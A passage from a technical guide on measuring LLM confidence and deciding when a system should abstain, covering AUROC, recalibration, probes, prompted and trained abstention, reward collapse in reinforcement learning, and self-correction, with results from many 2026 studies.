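Recalibration helps here because it shows the operator that the system shouldn't answer at all. But it can't reduce the loss below 1, because no threshold separates the 48 right answers from the 52 wrong ones. With the 75/25 score, a threshold of 80% withholds everything, but any threshold between 25% and 75% withholds every wrong answer and no right ones.

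AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher score. A recalibration curve that always rises keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled cases, works this way. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which can turn a small difference into a tie but never reverses the order. Recalibration can improve the ranking if it uses a separate curve for each subject, because the subject is new information.

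Subramani and colleagues found that recalibration can add little. They scored confidence with a metric called EURO. For a given break-even confidence *u*, the system earns 1 − *u* points for each right answer it gives and *u* points for each wrong answer it withholds. The total is then divided by what a perfect confidence score would earn. They averaged the result over all values of *u* from 0 to 1.

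Subramani and colleagues averaged results over six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on APIGen, which tests whether models call software tools correctly. Recalibration cut the calibration error of token probabilities from 0.22 to 0.02 and raised average EURO from 0.53 to 0.78, but using the same base rate as the confidence score for every answer also yields about 0.78. Their best probe reached an average EURO of 0.88, with a calibration error of 0.06.

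An overconfident model's confidence scores can still help find its errors. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident on medical questions, with a calibration error of 0.33, but its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

### The condition on withheld cases

Even a score that ranks answers well can lead to abstentions that cost more than they save. The earlier test for withholding one group of answers also applies to all the withheld answers together. Withholding them beats answering everything only if

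share of withheld answers that would have been wrong > cost of abstaining / cost of a wrong answer

If withholding an answer has a loss of 1 and a wrong answer has a loss of 5, withholding reduces total loss only when more than one in five of the withheld answers are wrong. A threshold can meet this condition and still be too strict. In the 1,000-question example, withholding both the 50% and 85% groups meets it, because 29% of the withheld answers are wrong, but gives a higher loss than withholding only the 50% group.

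The condition is harder to meet for accurate models, because even their low-confidence answers are mostly right. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about satellite images and recorded their stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5 and only 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna. But Opus was right in 79% of its low-confidence runs, so withholding those answers reduces loss only if a wrong answer causes more than about 4.8 times as much loss as an abstention. For GPT-6 Luna, which was right in 53.5% of its low-confidence runs, the threshold is about 2.2 times. Abstention can therefore be more useful for the model with the lower AUROC.

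The result was more extreme in the rheumatology study, where a threshold of 0.90 withheld 37 of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Spanish questions, only 3 of which were wrong. If an error carries 10 times the loss of an abstention, as a 0.90 threshold implies, withholding these answers added 37 units of loss and prevented 30. The model's probabilities were too low, so a threshold chosen on labelled cases would have been lower.

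### The floor set by confident errors

Some errors have the highest score that the model ever gives. If the system answers anything at all, it gives these answers too. In the best case, the score separates all the other errors perfectly from the right answers, and the loss is

floor = share of confident errors × cost of a wrong answer + share of other errors × cost of abstaining

Suppose the building managers' assistant gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and 8 of those errors have the top score. If a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and an abstention a loss of 1, the floor on the average loss per question is 0.08 × 10 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.92. A score that identified every error would reduce the loss to 0.20. Never answering gives a loss of 1, so even in the best case, the assistant is barely worth using with this score. Recalibration and additional labels can't lower the floor. To do that, the operator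 needs a score based on different information, or a model that makes fewer errors with the top score.

AUROC is a poor guide to the floor because it averages over the whole ranking. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used about 1,270 questions and reports AUROC and the number of errors with a confidence score of at least 0.90. The last column gives the loss if the system withholds every answer that scores below 0.90, counting 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention.

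| Model | AUROC | Answers at 0.90 or above | Wrong among them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 877 | 15 (1.7%) | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 979 | 26 (2.7%) | 0.43 |
| Clef | 0.865 | 832 | 28 (3.4%) | 0.57 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 1,042 | 77 (7.4%) | 0.79 |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 1,017 | 110 (10.8%) | 1.07 |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 199 | 6 (3.0%) | 0.89 |

Clef and Mercury Decide have the same AUROC, but Mercury makes almost three times as many errors above the threshold. Solar Decide does worse than a system that never answers, though a stricter threshold might help. Kev 4B has the lowest AUROC. It makes few confident errors, but it withholds 84% of its answers.

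A newer model can have a higher AUROC and still be almost as confident in its mistakes. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) measured the stated confidence of 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions on which the older one had been confidently wrong. On the rest, its confidence fell by less than 3 points out of 100, so those errors are about as hard to catch as before. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80, and confidence in the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81.

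### Which scores catch which errors

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, compared several scores on two small models. For each score, they chose a threshold on 500 calibration questions and tested how well the score predicted whether the model could solve a problem. They measured this with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the solvable and unsolvable problems. A value of 1 is perfect, and random decisions get about 0.5. They computed agreement and semantic entropy from five samples.

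| Score | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, science | OLMo2-7B, maths | OLMo2-7B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Mean token probability | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Agreement | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Agreement between repeated answers was the most reliable score, and stated confidence was close to useless for OLMo2-7B on maths. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, added little, presumably because the answers were numbers and letters that are easy to match without it. The test may favour agreement because the labels also came from repeated sampling, with a maths problem counted as solvable if any of five attempts was right.

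Stated confidence does much better with larger and newer models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared it with agreement among ten samples. In one test, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, against 0.75 for agreement. The figures were 0.81 and 0.73 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 0.81 and 0.79 for Qwen3.5 397B. Agreement was ahead only for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 0.81 to 0.79. Agreement probably did worse for the newer models because a stronger model tends to repeat the same answer even when it is wrong, and comparing samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Stated confidence did worse in two other tests in the paper, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.75 for the same four models.

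The satellite-image questions in *EarthRecord* are among the few tests of the current frontier models. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra. Smaller models scored lower, at 0.70 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna.

Maths seems to be harder. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), stated confidence on maths problems had an AUROC of only 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while a trained estimator that also used a model's hidden activations reached 0.88. (The comparison is loose, because each score rates a different model's answers.)

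Probes improved most on recalibration when errors were penalised heavily. Subramani and colleagues report no AUROC, but on MMLU their best probe had an average EURO of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for recalibrated token probabilities. At break-even confidences above two-thirds, where a wrong answer loses more than twice what a right one gains, the probe scored 0.80 and recalibration 0.74. For Gemma 3 12B on APIGen, most of their probes did better with 25 labelled examples than recalibration did with 1,000. On summaries of scientific papers, the probes were hardly better than recalibration, but the labels there were crude, since a summary counted as right if its word overlap with a reference passed a fixed limit.

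Two scores with similar AUROCs can carry different information. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions, of which it answered 75.5% correctly. Stated confidence predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.74, and token probability did so with an AUROC of 0.76. The researchers then showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct. Among the wrong answers, token probability did no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject, while stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.7. They conclude that stated confidence draws partly on an evaluation that happens after the model writes its answer.

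In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), combining stated confidence with agreement gave the highest average AUROC, which suggests that combining scores may help.

Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations just after the answer. Its AUROC of 0.986 measures how well it predicts whether Gemma will say its answer is correct, not whether the answer is actually correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so its verdict has an AUROC of only about 0.65 as a test of correctness. A probe that predicted this verdict perfectly would be no better at detecting errors. To find errors, one has to train the probe on whether the answers were right, as Subramani and colleagues did.

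### Scores on shifted data

A probe can lose most of its value on a different task. Kumaran and colleagues tested a probe trained on trivia on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its AUROC for predicting the model's verdict fell from 0.986 to 0.587, but a probe trained on MNLI reached 0.934 on trivia. The direction that works would be hard to predict, so a probe needs a new test for each new task. The ACUTE results don't show whether probes transfer between tasks, because Subramani and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of data.

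How well a confidence score finds errors also depends on how the model is asked for its confidence. Cacioli compared stated confidence on MMLU with an earlier test in which 20 of the same models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. A model's AUROC in one test did not predict its AUROC in the other (rank correlation 0.00).

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six AI agents on 41 invented finance questions, three times each, first with only the relevant documents and then with a full folder that included many irrelevant ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate rose from 15% to 33%, and none of these wrong answers were forced by a search limit. Stated confidence did not fully identify the errors. The test is small and some of its conclusions depend on the automatic grader, but many deployed agents have to search through folders like this.

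### A short test procedure

An operator can test a score in five steps:

1. Collect labelled answers from the intended use and record the score for each. Leave out answers with no score. In an earlier version of Cacioli's study, the software had filled in 50 for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 confidence values. The model's AUROC was 0.53 with these values and 0.80 without them.
2. Sort the answers into groups by score and plot the accuracy of each group. If the line is flat, the score can't help. If it rises, compare the error rate in the lowest groups with the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of a wrong answer.
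3. Compute the AUROC with a confidence interval. The interval depends heavily on the number of errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92 on 108 questions, but it made only six errors. GPT-5.5 made none, so it had no AUROC.
4. Read the wrong answers in the top-scoring group and look for a common cause, such as a topic, an ambiguous question or a mistaken label. Their number also gives an estimate of the floor. In *EarthRecord*, Gemini 3 Flash gave high confidence in 89% of its runs and was wrong in 15% of those. GPT-6 Astra gave high confidence in 45% and was wrong in about 1% of those.
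5. Repeat these checks for each important subgroup. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 92% of the satellite questions that it could answer by calculation and 66% of those that needed a map, but its average confidence fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. In Cacioli's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, 0.89 on applied and professional subjects, and 0.49 on natural science. Small subgroups need caution, though. Half of Cacioli's combinations of model and subject group had 20 errors or fewer, and a model's pattern across subjects in one half of the questions barely predicted its pattern in the other half. If a subgroup has too few errors to judge, label more cases from it before giving it a threshold of its own.

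## Getting a model to abstain by prompting or training

Once a score can separate right answers from wrong ones, ordinary code can compare it with the threshold after the model has answered. The operator can also describe the losses from errors and abstentions in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, or train the model to abstain without such instructions. Code needs a score and some labelled cases, but the operator can change the threshold at any time. A prompt needs neither a score nor labelled cases, so it is the easiest to try. Training takes the most resources and fixes one policy in the model's weights, but it can also improve the answers.

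### Stating the penalty in the prompt

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become more cautious when the penalty for errors rises. In their test, RiskEval, they told ten models, all from 2025, that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and asked the models to answer or abstain and to state their confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths).

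Over this range of penalties, the break-even confidence rises from 9% to 99%, so a model that followed the scoring would go from answering nearly everything to abstaining on most hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, abstention rates hardly changed. Stated confidence didn't change either, which is correct because a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. The models' mistake was making the same decision at a given confidence whatever the penalty. The small models that Yamin and colleagues tested failed differently, by changing their probabilities when they saw payoffs.

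To measure the damage, Wang and colleagues calculate the regret of each decision. It is zero if the model is on the correct side of the threshold, given its own stated confidence. Otherwise,

regret = (1 + λ) × |stated confidence − break-even confidence|

Suppose λ is 9, so the break-even confidence is 90%, and a model answers with 70% confidence. Its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2. Abstaining would have scored 0, so the regret is 2. Dividing by 1 + λ gives 0.2, the gap between the confidence and the threshold. The table shows results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, with regret and scores divided by 1 + λ. The last column shows the score if code applies the break-even threshold to the model's stated confidence.

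| Model | Mean stated confidence | Regret | Score, model decides | Score, code decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.16 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 0.37 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 0.17 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

All ten models scored higher when code decided when to abstain than when the model decided, but every score in the last column is still below 0, the score for never answering. On questions this hard, withholding answers at random would also have raised the scores, so only part of the gain can come from using the model's confidence. On GPQA Diamond, where the models know more, the same rule raised all ten scores by less, between 0.02 and 0.16 on average over all penalties.

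Regret is a poor guide to the actual loss because it is calculated as if the model's stated confidence were accurate. Qwen3-Next has the lowest regret in the table but also the lowest score. It reported such high confidence in its wrong answers that answering looked almost justified. A model could reduce its regret to nearly zero by claiming 100% confidence every time.

Explicitly telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference, which suggests that they had not merely overlooked the connection. Operators would therefore do better to calculate the threshold from the losses involved and have code apply it, since a model of this generation probably won't do so when given a penalty.

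### Prompts that do change behaviour

Other prompts have large effects. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a request for stated confidence, payoffs that reward abstention, and five norms, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile when *p* − (1 − *p*) exceeds 0.4, so the break-even confidence is 70%.

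After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to see which withheld answers would have been right. Their score is the share of would-be errors that the model withholds minus the share of would-be right answers that it withholds. Perfect selection gives 1 and random abstention gives 0. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones.

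| Prompt or rule | Answered | Wrong among answers | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 97% | 53% | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" allowed when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 0.35 |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| I-CALM without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| I-CALM without norms | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |
| I-CALM without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 0.48 |

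Removing any element of the prompt made the selection worse. Without the request for confidence, the model withheld far too many answers. But the only comparison at matched coverage is between the full prompt and the threshold on stated confidence, and the threshold did slightly better.

The prompt beat the threshold on the other two models, narrowly on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (32.2% errors against 33.0%) and clearly on Llama 3 8B (51.5% against 57.1%). Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improves selection by 28.7% over the strongest baseline at matched coverage. That figure averages an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three. The case for letting a prompt decide whether to abstain is therefore strongest for models whose stated confidence is poor, and it may not extend to better ones.

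Better selection doesn't guarantee a lower loss if the model answers too often for the payoffs. At the announced payoffs, a system that never answered would earn 0.40 points per question. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34, Gemini about 0.37 and Llama about 0.21. GPT-5 mini would have earned about 0.45 with the plain permission to say "I don't know", because that prompt happened to make it much more cautious.

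Nobody can predict how cautious a given wording will make a given model. With a prompt that allowed them to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions, Gemini 70% and Llama 0.2%. An operator who moved this prompt from Gemini to Llama would unintentionally have a system that answered almost no questions.

Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, and these tests help to explain the RiskEval result. Multiplying the penalty for an error by 100 raised the break-even confidence from 70% to about 99%, but the share of would-be errors that the model withheld barely changed, from 48% to 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 instead increased that share to 78%. The model should then have abstained every time, because 40 points is more than any answer could earn, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers that it would have got right.

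In decision theory, raising the penalty for wrong answers and raising the reward for abstaining describe the same change in relative costs, but the model responded to them differently. If the costs have to go into the prompt, it is probably better to express them as a reward for abstaining and then check the coverage on real cases.

### Do models use their confidence at all?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a model's confidence does affect its decision to answer, though one might conclude otherwise from RiskEval. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and first asked models to choose one, with no way to abstain. They used the recalibrated probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence score. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option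 for abstaining.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of questions correctly in the first round. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones. A rise of 10 points in confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. Confidence had about ten times as strong an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find the answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Kumaran and colleagues call this its implicit threshold, which nobody had told it to use. However, GPT-4o shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, and confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

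To test whether low confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations while it processes a question. The pattern was the average activations on 25 high-confidence questions minus the average on 25 low-confidence ones. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when they lowered its confidence as far as possible, and 7.0% when they raised it.

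This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear that confidence alone does. The researchers ranked the questions by the gap in probability between the best answer and the abstention option, so the pattern may also contain a direct tendency to choose or avoid that option. In their statistical analysis, a shift in confidence accounts for about two-thirds of the effect, and a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision accounts for about a quarter.

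In a final experiment, they gave the models a threshold, for example "answer if you are more than 60% confident". GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the number it was given. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only 46%. The same fitted rule predicts that, with a stated threshold of 90%, it would abstain more often than not even at full confidence.

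Given the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. They used the one that produced 100% abstention. So the same request can either work or fail almost completely depending on how it is worded.

To follow stated costs, a model has to judge how likely its answer is to be right, convert the costs into a threshold and compare the two. The steering and implicit-threshold results suggest that models do the first and last steps. In RiskEval, they seem to fail at the conversion, so each model keeps the threshold it learned in training. When the prompt states the threshold, the model does not need to convert the costs, and its behaviour changes, although imprecisely. This explanation of the findings is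 an inference, because the studies used different models and kinds of question. The payoff experiment on GPT-5 mini supports it most directly, because it kept the model and questions the same and a hundredfold penalty still changed nothing.

A model can also use its confidence poorly when deciding whether to answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, only about 5 points higher than when it answered all of them. Its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.90 on another 1,000 questions from the same source. If the AUROC was as high on the test questions, a threshold that answered the same 43% of them would have got at least 81% right, since any more errors among the top-scoring answers would have lowered the AUROC. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. Still, the scores contained much more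 information than the model used in its decisions, and code could have used it by applying a threshold.

### Teaching a model to abstain

Training could in principle fix this by giving the model a better threshold. R-Tuning, a 2024 method, did so with ordinary examples. The developer runs the model on training questions, marks those it cannot answer, then trains it to express uncertainty on those and answer the rest. This training changes what the model knows, so the labels go out of date. The extra pass over the training questions also takes a lot of compute.

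Newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. No one has to decide in advance which questions are too hard. TruthRL, one of the best known, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −λ and abstaining scores 0. A model that is 60% likely to be right then averages 0.2 by answering when λ is 1 and −1.0 when λ is 4, so abstaining is better only in the second case. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) describes an early experiment on three models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in which reward with an error penalty led to better cost-based scores than right-or-wrong reward every time.

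The expected reward shows only which policy is best. It doesn't show that training will find it.

### How training can collapse

Suppose half of the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. If λ is 4.5, the break-even confidence is 82%. Answering earns an average of 0.45 on an easy question and loses an average of 3.4 on a hard one, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones, for an average reward of 0.225 per question.

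At the start of training, however, the model may barely be able to tell easy questions from hard ones, and whatever it learns about answering applies to both. Answering everything earns −1.475 on average because the large losses on hard questions outweigh the small gains on easy ones, so the model learns to stop answering both. With λ at 1, answering everything in the same mixture earns 0.1 on average, so a model that can't separate the questions learns to answer them all, although it could earn 0.4 by abstaining on the hard ones.

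One would expect a model that had stopped answering easy questions to recover, since it could still gain by answering them. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, show why it may take a very long time. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers. For a single question, the force that training applies to the tendency to answer is

force = *a*(1 − *a*) × (expected reward of answering − β × change in the tendency since the start)

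The second term in the brackets is the KL anchor, a standard penalty for moving away from the original model, and β is its strength. Developers rely on it to keep training from going too far. But both terms are multiplied by the same factor, which falls from 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 to about 0.0001 when *a* is 0.0001. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no signal from its reward, and the anchor barely pulls it back toward the original model.

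The developer may not notice, because the average reward rises throughout, from −1.475 towards 0 in the example.

According to the proof, the collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share the internal signal that controls answering, and the model can abstain during training. If the model's tendency to answer were independent for each question, training would approach the right threshold for each.

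Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions chosen to meet the first condition. They tracked 500 questions from outside the training set that the model could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer anyway, it still got 94–97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run where they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

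A single run with the 7B model collapsed just as fast and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps before it recovered. At the end, the median probability of answering was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many answerable questions. A developer with a normal training budget would probably have stopped the run long before it recovered.

### When the penalty disappears

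Training can also remove the effect of the penalty's size when it rescales rewards. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven out of eight responses abstain and one is wrong. With a penalty of λ, the average is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer gets a rescaled reward of −√7, or about −2.6, whatever λ is. A right answer in its place would get +2.6. Because an error counts as much as a right answer, the confidence threshold the model learns moves to 50%. In the example with λ at 4.5, training would encourage the model to answer questions on which it is between 50% and 82% likely to be right, even though answering them loses points on average under the intended scoring.

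Terven and colleagues point out a similar problem at the other extreme, when a model never abstains. They express the costs as a break-even confidence τ and award 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If all eight responses are answers, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average reward cancels the change. A model that never tries abstaining therefore can't learn to do so, however large the penalty.

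TruthRL largely avoids these problems because its penalty is 1, where the GRPO distortion has no effect, and its training questions may not meet the first condition for collapse. The risk is greater in the many applications that need a penalty well above 1.

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence *c*, and its reward is

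reward = α × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (outcome − *c*)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards honest confidence. On its own it would have an odd side effect. A model that is right 30% of the time and says so earns 0.79 on average, but if it gets worse and is right only 10% of the time, it earns 0.91, because its failures are easier to predict. Setting α above 1 removes the incentive to get worse. With α at 2, the two figures become 1.39 and 1.11.

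After training, code compares the reported confidence with the threshold. With α at 2, coverage for the 1.5B model rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In these runs, a small classifier read the confidence from the model's activations, so it is unclear whether the method works for confidence that a model states in words. The tests also covered only one family of older models. The version that collapsed had to make its choice in the first token, so models that refuse in free text might behave differently.

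### Trained abstention against a threshold

Two papers from October 2026 compare trained abstention with a threshold outside the model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, which adjusts the rewards during training to prevent collapse. They compared each trained model at matched coverage with two systems that applied a threshold to a probe's confidence score. One used the original model, and the other used a model trained by reinforcement learning for accuracy alone, with a reward of −1 for anything but a correct answer. The figures are selective risk, averaged over the three models and three sets of factual questions.

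| Compared at the coverage of | Trained abstention | Original model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than putting a threshold on the original model, but TruthRL did better. Zhang and colleagues used their counts of repaired, broken and withheld answers to find out why. Of the answers that TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to withhold. It did better because it gave better answers to the questions it answered, an improvement that training for accuracy also provides.

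The accuracy-trained model's lead over TruthRL is small and uneven. It averaged 1.5 points across the three versions of TruthRL tested and came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was 0.3 points better on average. On this evidence, it would be fair to call the two approaches equal in risk.

Training gives an operator less control over abstention than a confidence threshold, which can be changed without retraining. The three versions of TruthRL had abention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to break-even confidences of 25%, 50% and 75%. Coverage should have fallen substantially as the reward rose, but it changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings and rose from 38% to 46% in the ninth (Llama on PopQA). An operator who wanted a different break-even confidence would have to retrain the model, and might find that the new one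 behaves like the old one.

Training Llama for accuracy weakened some of its own confidence signals, including semantic entropy, so a threshold chosen before training may no longer work. A probe held up much better because the researchers refitted it to the trained model.

Terven and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to follow a stated threshold. They trained Qwen3-14B with break-even confidences of 60%, 75% and 90% in the prompt and tested it at 65% and 85%. They compared it with two alternatives outside the model. The filter prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true and calibrates the result on 500 questions. The selector is a copy of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to recognize correct ones. The table averages scores over both test thresholds. Higher scores are better, and a system that never answers scores 0.

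| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA answered | TriviaQA risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

The prompt alone did far worse than never answering. Reinforcement learning removed most of that loss by making the model much more cautious, but did not teach it to adjust to the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the best variant's coverage on TriviaQA fell by only 2 percentage points. Coverage fell by about as much in a variant whose reward ignored the stated threshold, so there is no sign that varying the reward taught the model to apply the costs.

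The selector gave more answers than the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. It scored higher in all three training runs, while the differences between the reinforcement-learning variants changed sign from run to run. It also took less time per run: three selector runs took 1.9 hours on one machine, and twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours. These results are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general because the runs used so little compute, but that amount is realistic for many operators.

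The automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong because they did not match the reference text. After a person reviewed 150 responses, with labels proposed by ChatGPT, the selector's lead on TriviaQA hardly changed.

The filter needed calibrated probabilities. With the original model's uncalibrated ones, it answered 71% of TriviaQA questions and scored −0.075. The filter was also too cautious at the higher threshold, where it released only 2 of 2,000 answers. The selector released 20.9% at that threshold, and 11.3% of those were wrong.

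On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, no method beat a system that never answers. The selector ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but it had learned and calibrated its probabilities on TriviaQA. At a break-even confidence of 65%, 46% of the answers it released were wrong, more than the 35% that could be wrong without a loss.

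## Using self-critique to revise an answer

Unlike a threshold, revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can also do the reverse.

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The model reads the question and its answer, and lists any errors it finds.
3. The model reads the question, the answer and the critique, and writes a final answer.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides prompts for this procedure. The critic should assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, and should report an error only if it can name a specific mistake. If it finds none, the last step keeps the original reasoning. A shorter version combines the critique and the revision in one prompt, and the shortest just repeats the question. Researchers call all three versions intrinsic self-correction if the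 model receives no test results, search results or labels between the two answers.

### The four outcomes

Revision can correct a wrong answer, make a right answer wrong, or leave either unchanged. The table shows these outcomes for the 1,000-question example, where the model gets 835 questions right and 165 wrong. Revision corrects 40% of the wrong answers and makes either 4% or 10% of the right ones wrong.

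| Outcome | 4% damage | 10% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 802 | 752 |
| Right becomes wrong | 33 | 83 |
| Wrong becomes right | 66 | 66 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 99 | 99 |
| Errors after revision | 132 | 182 |

Only the two middle outcomes change the number of errors. If *a* is the initial accuracy,

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × repair rate − *a* × damage rate

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if the repair rate times the number of initial errors exceeds the damage rate times the number of initially correct answers. In the example, the damage rate has to stay below 66/835, or about 7.9%. An operator who knows only that the model repairs 40% of its errors can't tell whether revision helps.

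Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, rearranges the condition into a break-even accuracy:

*a* < repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate)

If revision corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 4% of correct answers wrong, it improves the accuracy of any model that starts below 91%. If it makes 10% of correct answers wrong, the limit drops to 80%, and the model in the example is above that.

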